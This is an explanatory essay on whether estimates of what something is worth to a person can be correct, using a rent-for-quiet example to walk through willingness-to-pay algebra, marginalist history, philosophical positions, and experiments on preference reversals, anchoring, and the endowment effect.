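# Are There Correct Answers to How Much Things Are Worth to People?

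## What it means to ask what a thing is worth to someone

A thing's worth to a person is its value to that particular person, as distinct from its market price. People estimate it when they decide whether to pay more rent for a shorter commute, and governments do so when they decide whether a noise barrier would do enough good to justify its cost. Firms and computer programs now produce such estimates too. Economists have developed detailed methods for making them. Philosophers have asked whether these estimates can be correct and, if so, what makes them correct.

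Suppose Maya earns $3,000 a month and rents a flat on a main road. A flat of the same size and condition becomes available on the courtyard side of the building, where there is no traffic noise. What is the quiet worth to her?

### Four things Maya might be asking

Maya might only want to know the market price. Suppose quiet flats in her part of town rent for $200 a month more than noisy ones that are otherwise alike. She can work that out from the advertisements, and the figure is the same for her as for a deaf neighbour, so it can hardly be what the quiet is worth to either of them. Prices can also mislead about whole populations. *Using Happiness Surveys to Value Intangibles* (Van Praag and Baarsma, 2004) studied aircraft noise around Amsterdam Airport. Economists usually assume that differences in house prices capture all the harm from such noise, which requires the housing market to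 work well. The paper allowed for a market that does not, and valued the damage as the price difference plus a residual cost that prices leave out.

Or Maya might be asking how much extra rent she would pay before she preferred to stay where she is. The answer is a fact about her preferences, and the amount can be well above or below $200.

She might instead mean the good the flat would do her. Perhaps she would sleep through the night and stop getting headaches. Philosophers call this prudential value, meaning what is good or bad for a person, as distinct from what is morally right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* distinguishes claims that something is good for someone, which are usually about that person's welfare, from claims that something is simply good. The courtyard flat could be good for Maya even if it would be better overall for a couple with a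 newborn to have it. The good it would do her consists of sleep, happiness, or whatever else makes a life go well, rather than a sum of money.

Finally, she might be asking what sum she has reason to trade. This is the rent that would do her just as much good spent on something else as the quiet would. It may differ from the sum she would actually trade. Suppose lorries wake Maya several times a night, but she believes she stopped noticing the traffic years ago and blames her tiredness on her job. She might be willing to pay $146 and have reason to pay $300. If the estate agent's photographs have charmed her, she might instead be willing to pay more than she has reason to.

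In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern economics, drew up a list much like this one. He found that ordinary talk of value confuses three meanings: usefulness, urgency of desire, and the ratio at which one thing exchanges for another. He thought the confusion so hard to avoid that he resolved to stop using the word. He deliberately left out the sum a person has reason to trade. Economics, he wrote, treats people as they are and not as they ought to be, and it takes "the will or inclination of the person immediately concerned" as the only test of what is useful. Much of the philosophical argument about worth is over whether that test leaves anything out.

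### Calculating the sum she would trade

Economists distinguish two such sums. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to get a thing and be no worse off. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give a thing up and be no worse off. To calculate either for Maya we need a description of her preferences, which economists supply with a utility function: a formula that assigns a higher number to whatever situation she prefers. Let hers be

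utility = ln(income) + b in a quiet flat, and ln(income) in a noisy one,

where ln is the natural logarithm and b = 0.05. The logarithm builds in the idea that money matters less the more of it she has. An extra $100 adds less to her utility at $3,000 a month than at $1,000, while a rise of one per cent adds the same amount at any income. Setting b at 0.05 means that quiet does as much for her, on this scale, as a rise in income of about five per cent.

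For WTP, start Maya in the noisy flat with her full income y. She will pay up to the point where quiet with less money is exactly as good as noise with all of it:

ln(y − WTP) + b = ln(y)

Subtracting b from both sides and taking exponentials gives y − WTP = y·e^(−b), and so

WTP = y(1 − e^(−b)) = 3,000 × 0.0488 ≈ $146 a month.

For WTA, start her in the quiet flat with the same income and offer her money to move to the noisy one. She will take no less than the sum that makes up for the lost quiet:

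ln(y + WTA) = ln(y) + b

WTA = y(e^b − 1) = 3,000 × 0.0513 ≈ $154 a month.

Both sums are close to y × b, which is $150. They differ because paying leaves Maya slightly poorer, so each remaining dollar matters more to her, while compensation leaves her slightly richer. The gap is $7.50, or about five per cent, and it stays small as long as the sums are small relative to her income. If b were 0.5, the sums would be about $1,180 and $1,946, but few people would benefit that much from a quieter bedroom. The theory therefore predicts that, for ordinary purchases, it hardly matters whether one asks what people would pay or what compensation they would accept, but experimenters have often measured a much wider gap.

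The gap depends partly on the choice of a logarithm. If every dollar mattered equally to Maya at every income, there would be no gap. A background paper for the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* discusses whether to use a linear or a logarithmic form.

The algebra also doesn't require the utility function to measure preferences, so anyone who puts a figure on worth has to say what it does measure. Fujiwara (2013) describes a method called wellbeing valuation, which uses people's reports of their happiness or satisfaction with life to estimate how much income would offset a change in a good that isn't sold in any market. The results are used in cost-benefit analysis just as sums derived from preferences are. If Maya's formula describes how satisfied she would be, $146 is the rent at which moving would leave her exactly as satisfied as before, whether or not she would choose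 to pay it. If it describes how well her life would go, $146 is the most she has reason to pay.

### What it would take for an answer to be correct

Maya's brother tells her that the quiet is worth $146 a month to her. Calling his statement correct could mean at least four things, and disputes about value often go wrong because people shift from one meaning to another.

The least demanding standard is that his statement can be true or false. "The rent is due on Friday" meets this standard, but "Good luck with the move!" does not.

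A further requirement is that a judge cannot make a claim about worth true just by stating it. Some statements do become true when someone makes them, as when an auctioneer declares a lot sold. If worth worked this way, the brother would be right simply because he had spoken, and so would a surveyor who put the figure at $90. Nobody could make a mistake in judging worth, and there would be no point in judging it carefully.

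A still stronger requirement is that the answer not depend on Maya's attitudes. Philosophers call a truth stance-independent if it holds whatever anyone thinks, wants or feels about it. It is a stance-independent truth that the courtyard flat is on the third floor, but it is much less clear whether there could be such a truth about how much its quiet is worth to Maya.

One might also mean that there is a single exact number, so that $146 is right and $140 is wrong, but worth may be too inexact for that.

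An answer can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. In the calculation above, it is true that Maya's WTP is $146, her brother's saying so does not make it true, and the sum is exact to the cent. But it depends entirely on her attitudes, since if she cared less about noise, both b and her WTP would be smaller. Someone else might accept stance-independence but reject exactness, holding that unbroken sleep is good for Maya whatever she wants, but that no exact sum of money matches it.

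What a thing is worth to someone can be subjective, in that it depends on the person who values it, while claims about that worth are objectively true or false. People often argue that because worth is subjective, there is no right answer about it, but as it stands this doesn't follow. Maya's preferences depend on Maya, yet some claims about them are still wrong. A brother who insists that she would happily pay $400 is mistaken, just as a doctor can be mistaken about whether a patient is in pain, even though pain is subjective. Maya can be wrong about herself too. Suppose she says she would pay $400, but when the flat comes up at $250, she finds that she would rather keep the money. If she understands the offer and hasn't changed her mind, then what she said was false, because it didn't match her own preferences.

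### How economists moved value into the valuer

When Jevons wrote, the prevailing view among economists in England traced a thing's value to labour, or more broadly to the cost of producing it, rather than to the person valuing it. This was chiefly a theory of what goods exchange for. On this view, the value of Maya's flat would depend mostly on the builders' hours and the cost of the thick walls, and her dislike of traffic would matter little.

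Other theories explained a thing's value by its usefulness rather than its cost, but they faced a puzzle that Jevons quotes from Adam Smith. Nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for hardly anything, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal.

In the early 1870s, Jevons in Britain, Carl Menger in Austria-Hungary and Léon Walras in France and Switzerland independently found a way around the puzzle. Historians call this the marginal revolution. Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, ranks it as a formative event in the history of economic reasoning, perhaps the most formative. Roncaglia (2009) describes it as a turn away from the approach of David Ricardo, the leading classical economist, towards a subjective theory of value.

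They answered Smith by looking at the last unit of a thing rather than the whole supply. Jevons observed that a first quart of water a day keeps a person alive and several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, but an extra gallon beyond that hardly matters. The total utility of water is enormous, but the utility of the next small addition, which Jevons called the final degree of utility, is nearly zero. This final degree of utility determines how much of anything else people will give for water. Labour still affects value, but only by making a thing more or less plentiful, which changes what one more unit is worth.

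Menger, in *Principles of Economics*, made the same point with a village that needs a thousand pails of water a day and has a brook that supplies a hundred thousand. A single pail has no value to the villagers, because they could lose it without going short. If a drought cuts the flow to five hundred pails, every pail has value, although the water is unchanged. Likewise, nobody pays extra for quiet in a hamlet with no road.

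Of the three, Menger had the most to say about whether valuations can be mistaken. He called value "entirely subjective in nature" and denied that it exists outside human consciousness, but he also called it "nothing arbitrary". A good has value for us when we recognise that satisfying some need depends on having it. We can be wrong about that dependence, so "men can be in error about the value of goods". Menger called the mistaken value imaginary value. Suppose Maya pays extra for a flat with triple glazing because she thinks her sleep depends on the glazing, but the noise turns out to come up through the floor from a workshop.

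Menger's definition works less well for the opposite mistake. Value, as he defines it, requires that a person be conscious of depending on the thing. In the case where Maya does not know that lorries are waking her, the definition, taken literally, implies that quiet has no value for her until she finds out. That seems wrong, because most of us would say that quiet was worth something to her all along and that she had failed to notice. To say so, we need a notion of worth that does not depend on her being aware of it.

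In *Économique et Mécanique*, Walras (1909) wrote that pure economics studies how prices depend on people's preferences, whether or not those preferences are justified, either morally or in light of people's own real interests. He considered morality a separate science and said there might be another that taught people how to be happy. But he insisted that need is a quantity, even though it is an inner fact that nobody else can observe, because each of us knows which of two things we need more.

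He printed the essay with a 1901 letter from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who agreed only up to a point. Poincaré wrote that he could say one satisfaction was greater than another, since he preferred it, but could not say it was two or three times as great except by an arbitrary convention. He compared satisfaction to temperature before thermodynamics, when people measured it by the expansion of mercury but could have used another substance just as well. In his view, any function can represent satisfaction as long as it rises whenever satisfaction rises, and the results worth having are those that don't depend on which function is chosen.

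Maya's case shows what he meant. If we replace her utility function with its exponential, her utility becomes income × e^b in the quiet flat and just income in the noisy one. The new formula ranks all her options exactly as the old one did, and solving (y − WTP) × e^b = y still gives $146. But quiet now multiplies her utility by 1.05 instead of adding 0.05, so as a description of her preferences, the 0.05 was never an amount of satisfaction.

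Jaffé (1976), in *Menger, Jevons and Walras De-Homogenized*, complains that historians have made the three founders sound more alike than they were. Jevons started from Jeremy Bentham's project of calculating pleasures and pains. Menger pictured people as ill-informed and prone to error, and did not set out to explain prices. Walras had worked on a theory of interconnected markets for more than a decade before he arrived at the idea of marginal utility, late in 1872, with the help of a professor of mechanics. He wanted it to complete his model of the market, and had little interest in a theory of how individuals value things.

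The differences matter because the phrase "subjective theory of value" covers both the claim that prices depend on what people want and the claim that a thing's worth to a person consists in how much that person wants it. Walras needed only the first claim, and its success in economics is no evidence for the second. We can explain the price of cigarettes by how much smokers want them without supposing that cigarettes do smokers that much good.

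### Four philosophical answers to Maya

Philosophers disagree about two of the things Maya might be asking: how much good the flat would do her, and how much she has reason to pay. They don't dispute the rent differential of $200, and if she has settled preferences about noise and money, they don't need to dispute that she would pay $146.

Realism is the view that some value judgements are true independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist will tell Maya that quiet does her a certain amount of good whether or not she cares about it, and that she should consider how she sleeps as well as what she wants. The realist need not promise her an exact figure.

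Anti-realism, the denial of realism, takes several forms. One is error theory, which holds that value judgements are attempts to state facts, but fail because there are no such facts. An error theorist can agree with Maya about the rent, her preferences and the number of times she wakes at night, but would deny that any further fact makes $146 the right amount to pay. The theory may not apply to Maya's question, however. J. L. Mackie, its best-known defender, applied it only to claims that things are good without being good for anyone or relative to any purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

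Expressivism is the view that a value judgement expresses a practical attitude, such as a plan or a preference, rather than describing a fact. On this view, when Maya concludes that quiet is worth $146 to her, she is settling on a plan to pay up to that much. A friend who replies that it is worth far more is disagreeing with her about what to do, not correcting a report of her own psychology.

Constructivism is the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes. A constructivist would ask Maya what she cares about and work out what follows from it. If nothing matters more to her than her painting, and she cannot paint with the lorries going past, then quiet may be worth a good deal more to her than $146, and she can be mistaken about this until she thinks it through. On a simpler view, the answer also depends on her attitudes, but her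 preferences count exactly as they stand, so quiet is worth $146 to her.

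## Worth as what a person actually prefers, and the experiments that test this

Most economists take Maya's preferences as they stand. On this standard view, if $146 a month is the most she would pay for the quiet flat, the quiet is worth $146 a month to her. That figure is a fact about her, like her height, so anyone who puts it much higher or lower is mistaken.

This view has several advantages. A government that wants to value a noise barrier for ten thousand households needs only an estimate of what those households would give up to have it, not a theory of the good life. The view also doesn't assume that people are selfish. Maya may want the quiet mainly for a sister who stays at weekends, and her preference counts just the same. No one has to measure satisfaction, for the reason Poincaré gave Walras. The view also explains why voluntary exchange tends to leave people better off by their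 own standards. If the landlord would accept any premium above $120 and Maya would pay up to $146, then at $130 both get something they prefer, and no third party has to judge what is good for either.

All this assumes that Maya has a preference between quiet and money before anyone asks her. Whether she does depends partly on what a preference is.

### Patterns of choice or states of mind

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer behaviour without utility or satisfaction. He started from what people buy and required their choices to be consistent. If someone picks one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must not pick the second on another occasion when she could have afforded the first. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger condition, which also rules out cycles among several bundles, lets an economist reconstruct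 a ranking from purchases. Economists call this approach revealed preference. On its strictest reading, the ranking only summarises a person's choices, and there is no underlying preference to discover.

Philosophers call the strict reading behaviourism. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reject it in favour of mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental phenomena even though, like electrons, they can't be observed directly. Dietrich and List also reject the opposite extreme, the view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes.

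The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), argues for mentalism by pointing to the role of belief. Suppose Maya turns down the courtyard flat because she has heard, wrongly, that a nightclub is about to open behind it. Her refusal doesn't show that she prefers traffic. To work out what she prefers, we have to know what she believes, and beliefs are no easier to observe than preferences. For Hausman, a preference is a comparison of two alternatives that takes into account everything about them that matters to the person. People can compare alternatives in this way even if they will never get to choose between them. Maya may well prefer, for example, that the city had never built the road.

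Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, acknowledges that most philosophers in the area side with the mentalists, but argues that the behavioural interpretation is more defensible than they suppose. An economist who only wants to forecast demand for quiet flats can use patterns of choice without knowing what produces them.

Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, has proposed a third option, which treats a preference as a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. Solubility is also a disposition. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever drops it in water, and substances with quite different structures can be soluble. Similarly, two people could share a preference although different things go on in their heads, and even a firm could have one.

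The dispute affects what counts as a correct valuation. If preferences are patterns of choice, a valuation of the quiet is correct when it matches what Maya would choose, and her consistent choices cannot misrepresent her preferences. If preferences are mental states, her choices are only evidence of them, and behaviour alone may not settle what they are. If preferences are dispositions, their steadiness matters. Maya might pay $146 after a bad night and $90 after a good one, and we could still say her preference varies with tiredness. But if the sum changed with every irrelevant detail of how we asked her, it would be hard to say what fact about Maya a valuation should match.

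### How to get an honest figure

The landlord can't find out Maya's WTP by asking her, because she will expect him to charge whatever she says and will name a lower figure. If a researcher asks and no money is at stake, she has little reason to think hard. Economists therefore look for incentive-compatible methods, in which people do best for themselves by answering truthfully. The most common one for a single buyer comes from a 1964 paper by Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. For Maya, it would work as follows.

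1. Maya writes down the highest monthly premium she would pay for the courtyard flat.
2. The landlord draws a premium at random from a range that she knows in advance, say $0 to $300. Nothing she writes can affect the draw.
3. If the drawn premium is at or below her figure, she gets the flat and pays the drawn premium. If it is above her figure, she stays where she is and pays nothing extra.

Suppose her true WTP is $146 and she writes $170. For most draws the exaggeration changes nothing. If the landlord draws $90 she gets the flat for $90, and if the draw is $250 she stays put, just as if she had written $146. The exaggeration matters only if the draw is between $146 and $170, because then she has to take the flat for more than it is worth to her. If she writes $120 instead, the understatement matters only if the draw is between $120 and $146, because then she misses a flat she would have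 been glad to take at that price. Writing $146 avoids both mistakes, whatever the landlord draws. To get a WTA, a researcher reverses the procedure, and the owner sells at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the figure she wrote.

But a small misstatement costs Maya very little. If every premium between $0 and $300 is equally likely, an error of *d* dollars has a *d*/300 chance of affecting the outcome, and costs her *d*/2 on average when it does. Her expected loss is *d*²/600, which is about 96 cents a month for a $24 error and 17 cents for a $10 error. So the procedure gives her a reason to avoid large errors, but hardly any reason to work out whether her answer is $146 or $150.

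It also works only for someone who understands the rules and has a figure to report. If Maya has no settled WTP, she will still write down a number, and the landlord will not be able to tell it from a settled one.

### What brain scans add

In 2007 Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel used the procedure to look for a value signal in the brain. They had hungry volunteers bid for snacks in a scanner. On some trials the volunteers decided how much to bid, and on others a computer told them. When people set their own bids, activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain, rose with the amount they were willing to pay. So did activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The correlation was absent when the computer set the bids, so the signal wasn't just a response to bidding or to seeing a large number.

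Other teams have found similar signals for other goods. In *Pay What You Want!*, a pilot study of people buying music, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and two nearby regions rose with the prices they paid. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) worried that the variety of tasks in earlier research had obscured which regions matter, so their meta-analysis, *Economic value in the Brain*, used studies that followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

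The scanner records activity while a person is deciding, and we would expect a signal at that moment whether the brain retrieved a stored value or had just made one up. The signal therefore doesn't show that the brain stores a price for each snack, which a truthful bid would reveal. The signal also responds to information unrelated to the physical product. In a 2008 experiment, Plassmann and others gave people the same wine twice with different price labels, and both the reported pleasantness and the activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex were higher with the expensive label. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, which used bids for snacks, also reports context effects in the human frontal cortex.

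The signal also doesn't measure how much a snack benefits a person. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, the "subjective value" that correlates with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is what a person chooses, as distinct from what they consciously find pleasant. These scans are decent evidence against the strictest behaviourists, since something in the brain varies with willingness to pay, but they are not evidence that it existed before the person was asked.

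### Preferences that reverse

A preference that exists before the question should come out the same under any reasonable way of asking. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, tested this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

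The bets have almost the same average payoff, about $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between the bets in each pair and, separately, price each bet. People often chose the safe bet but put the higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students in one experiment, 127 did this in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

No single ranking can produce both answers. Suppose Ben chooses the safe bet but says it is worth $4 to him and the long shot $5. If those prices are right, he thinks the long shot is as good as $5 and the safe bet only as good as $4, so he should have chosen the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that poor incentives or some other flaw in the psychologists' methods had caused the reversals,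 but the reversals persisted under a series of controls.

Defenders of the standard view found a subtler objection. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1987 that the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure may fail to get truthful prices for lotteries from people who depart from expected utility theory, the usual model of rational choice under risk. Such people might have consistent preferences that the procedure distorts. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran a test that avoided this problem. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to inconsistent preferences between options, and nearly two-thirds to people overpricing the long shot. A person who has to answer in dollars seems to give extra weight to the dollar prize and too little to the odds.

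If that diagnosis is right, the reversals are less damaging to the standard view than they first seem, because people may have a fairly consistent ranking of the bets and lose it when they value the bets in money. But WTP is also a value in money, so the worry about Maya's $146 remains.

### Social security numbers and the price of noise

Researchers call a preference constructed if a person forms it only when answering a question or making a choice. The best-known evidence that valuations are constructed comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. The purchases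 were real, and the researchers used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to settle the price offers.

Students in the top fifth by social security number offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16, although the digits should have made no difference. Across the six products, students with numbers above the median gave values between 57 and 107 per cent higher than the rest. But more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

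Ariely and colleagues explain the combination by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. A shopper might be sure that an ordinary bottle is worth between $5 and $30 to her, and a rare one between $10 and $50. At $25 she could say yes or no to either. If she says yes to the ordinary bottle at that price, she will then price the rare one above $25 to stay consistent. Her later answers are orderly, but they all depend on a first answer that could easily have been different.

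Wine and keyboards have shop prices, and the students may have been trying to guess them. The next experiments therefore used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price, and this makes them unusually relevant to Maya. In one of them, 132 participants heard a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones. Most were then asked whether they would hypothetically hear it again for a set amount, either 10 cents or 50 cents, and the rest were not asked. All of them then named the least they would take to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds, over nine rounds with real payments. Their average WTA was about 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question, and 44 cents without either question. They wanted more for longer noises, on average 28, 49 and 66 cents, and the effect of the opening question did not fade over the nine rounds. The participants had already heard the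 noise, so they knew how unpleasant it was.

Another experiment used social security digits again, with stakes ten times higher. People with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average, and people with high numbers asked for $5.76. The order of the questions also mattered. People wanted $5.56 for a 300-second noise if they had just priced a 100-second one, but $3.65 if they had just priced a 600-second one. Presumably both groups had started near an arbitrary figure and moved up or down from it.

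When these participants ranked the 300-second noise against other annoyances, though, the social security number had no detectable effect. On average they placed the noise between just missing a bus and discovering that they had bought spoiled milk. But anchors still influenced people's answers in the paper's last experiment, where they traded one experience for another and no money was involved. That makes it harder to defend the standard view by reading the rankings as evidence that people knew how much they disliked the noise and were unsure only about dollars.

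In a follow-up, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers argued that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad. In one study, some students first considered whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry aloud, and others considered whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered to pay and the second demanded payment, with both groups naming larger amounts for longer readings.

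How much to trust these results depends partly on whether others can reproduce them. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Average WTA was 19.6 cents after the 10-cent question and 25.2 cents after the 50-cent question. This 29 per cent difference was about half the original, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.25). The difference disappeared without the original experiment's rule of counting every answer over 100 cents as 101.

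They also explain why readers should distrust a surprising result that rests on one experiment. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their discoveries will be wrong. A few successful independent replications make it much more likely that a result is true.

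Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna experiment was too imprecise to count as a failure to replicate. Its results were consistent both with no effect and with a percentage effect larger than the original one. Nearly half of the Italian valuations were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Relative to the effect of making the noise longer, the anchor's effect was about as large in Bologna as in Massachusetts. Maniadis and colleagues themselves urged caution about drawing conclusions from one small experiment.

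They raised a separate worry about the original data. One statistical test appeared to involve more people than were in the two groups it compared. There is an innocent explanation, since 132 participants in six groups would give the reported figure of 126 if the test pooled the variation across all six. But nobody can check this now because the data no longer exist.

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 estimates and found a large average effect, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which stayed large after they corrected for publication bias. Results varied enormously between studies. Effects appeared smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake, and the social security experiment had both features. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also found weaker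 effects for less informative anchors, but incentives made little or no difference. Most anchoring research concerns judgements of fact, such as the length of a river. For preferences, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the earlier results as inconsistent.

A threefold difference in what people will pay for a keyboard, caused only by their social security numbers, is probably not typical. Anchors that look like hints about a sensible price seem to have more influence than meaningless numbers, and a person who takes a hint may still have preferences of her own. But if people's preferences were settled, a meaningless number would not have even a small effect on what they will pay.

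### Mugs

Under the previous section's formula, the most Maya would pay for the quiet and the least she would accept to lose it differed by only $7.50. For someone with her income and a mug worth about $5, the same formula predicts a difference of less than one cent.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a coffee mug to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell, then held a market for the mugs. Since the mugs were handed out arbitrarily, owners and non-owners should have valued them alike on average, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The market's four rounds produced four, one, two and two trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, and the median buyer would pay at most $2.25 or $2.75, depending on the round.

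The students understood how to trade. In an earlier round they had traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum, and the number of trades was almost exactly as predicted. They also weren't bluffing to influence the price. In another of the experiments the researchers drew the price at random, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and the median owner still wanted $5.75 while the median buyer offered $2.25.

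A third group, the choosers, helped to locate the cause. They did not own a mug, and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Owners had the same options, ending up with the mug or the cash, yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. The gap came from owners' reluctance to give up a mug they had owned for a few minutes, more than from any reluctance to spend money. Knetsch had found the same thing without using money. When he gave students a mug and offered to swap it for a chocolate bar, 89 per cent kept the mug. When he gave students the chocolate and offered the mug, 10 per cent swapped. Given a straight choice, 56 per cent took the mug.

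Kahneman and colleagues call this the endowment effect and explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They think owners and buyers have real but different preferences, because preferences depend on a person's starting point. A defender of the standard view can accept this and say that there are two correct answers, one about gaining the mug and one about losing it. This is awkward, because an experimenter can change a person's starting point just by handing them a mug. If Maya's gap were as wide as the students', the value of quiet to her would more than double on the day she moved in, with no change in the quiet or in how she sleeps.

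### Whether practice reveals a preference

Charles Plott, who had helped to confirm preference reversals, interpreted experiments like these differently. In the 1990s he argued that people have underlying preferences but have to discover them. In his account, people new to a task, like the students with the mugs, act on impulse and make mistakes, but with practice, feedback and real incentives their choices come to reflect what they want.

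In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) combined all the precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against misunderstanding. In the working-paper version, they describe modifying the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and training people extensively in it before asking for any valuation. With these procedures, they found no significant gap between WTA and WTP for mugs.

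Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a reassessment under the same title, repeated the procedures. They too found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lotteries, and pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's unpublished data contained the same gap. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that they had aimed to test the endowment effect for goods such as mugs and candy bars, and that experimenters could turn that gap "on and off" by changing the procedure. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, followed Plott and Zeiler's method but found a gap for mugs. It appeared even among people who had made no plainly bad choices in the paid practice rounds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that confusion causes it. They found the same with USB sticks.

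So the procedure affects the prices people give, and nobody has a settled explanation of why. Training might clear up a misunderstanding, as Plott and Zeiler believe. It might also teach people that a careful person names the same price for buying and selling, which would close the gap without helping them discover how much they value the mug.

Evidence about experience outside the laboratory supports Plott better. In a 2003 paper, John List, one of the economists behind the Bologna replication, described an experiment at a sports-card show. He gave people one of two collectible items of similar value and let them swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did, compared with about 45 per cent of professional dealers. List also found that collectors who frequently traded behaved more like the dealers.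 James Cox and David Grether had similarly reported in 1996 that preference reversals became much rarer when people priced bets repeatedly in an auction.

One way to test whether people discover a value or construct it is to start them at different figures and let them practise. People who are discovering a value should drift towards the same figure, while people who are constructing one may each settle near where they began. Ariely and colleagues tried this with auctions for listening to their unpleasant noise, held in groups of six to eight. Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, but the groups still differed according to their starting figure. For the 30-second noise, groups that had started with a 10-cent question averaged 38 cents, and those that had started with a dollar averaged $1.32. Each market had therefore produced agreement on an arbitrary number. People in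 Cox and Grether's auctions also adjusted their bids towards the market price, so some of the consistency people show in repeated markets may be imitation.

The mug data are less clear. Kahneman and colleagues say the gap was stable over repeated markets, and in most of their experiments it was. But in the largest one, with 74 students, the ratio of the median seller's value to the median buyer's fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five markets. That looks like some kind of learning, though the ratio stayed well above one.

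### Two thousand birds, or two hundred thousand

Economists often have to rely on stated-preference surveys to value things that nobody buys. These surveys estimate a value from hypothetical votes or choices. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues ran a survey about migratory birds that die after landing in uncovered ponds of waste oil. They asked different groups what they would pay for netting that would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

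If the answers measure how much people value birds, the first 2,000 are worth 4 cents each to the average respondent, and the next 198,000 about four thousandths of a cent each. A person could have such preferences, but much more likely, respondents pictured a bird covered in oil, felt that something should be done, and named a sum that seemed decent. If so, the $80 measures the strength of that feeling, or perhaps the satisfaction of contributing, and is almost no evidence of how much people value 2,000 birds in particular.

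Critics of the study fairly object that the questionnaire also described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the bird population. To a respondent who paid attention to the percentages, the three programmes would have looked nearly the same size. Other surveys have found that people do pay more for more. Even so, the bird survey gives reason to be cautious about treating a dollar figure as the value of the thing in the question. The keyboard buyers at least expected more when they paid more, and the people who listened to the noise asked for more pay when it lasted longer. But they could compare several products or durations, while each of Desvousges's respondents saw only one number of birds.

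### Which goods have stable values

People are most consistent about things they value only for the money they bring. Buyers and sellers of redeemable tokens agreed at once because the experimenters had told them what each token was worth. Kahneman and colleagues expect the same of goods people hold for resale, and the results for card dealers support this.

Familiar goods that are easy to replace come next, but their values seem stable partly because their market prices are. If the shop next door sells a carton of milk for a dollar, Maya will never pay much more than that for one, and she'll be willing to sell one for slightly more. Her answers will be steady from week to week because the shop's price is steady, so we can learn little from them about what milk is worth to her, which might be a good deal more.

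People's rankings are more stable than the amounts of money they name. Nearly everyone ranked the better wine above the ordinary one, and the noise ranked the same among everyday annoyances whichever anchor people were given. This is weaker evidence for settled preferences than it seems, because a person who had never thought about wine would also rank the better bottle higher. When neither option is obviously better, as with a mug and a chocolate bar, many people's rankings depend on which one they already have.

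The amounts people put on things are least reliable for unfamiliar experiences and for public goods such as wildlife, where people aren't used to paying and have no later experience from which to learn that they paid too much. For these, the range of values that Ariely and colleagues describe fits the evidence better than a single hidden value.

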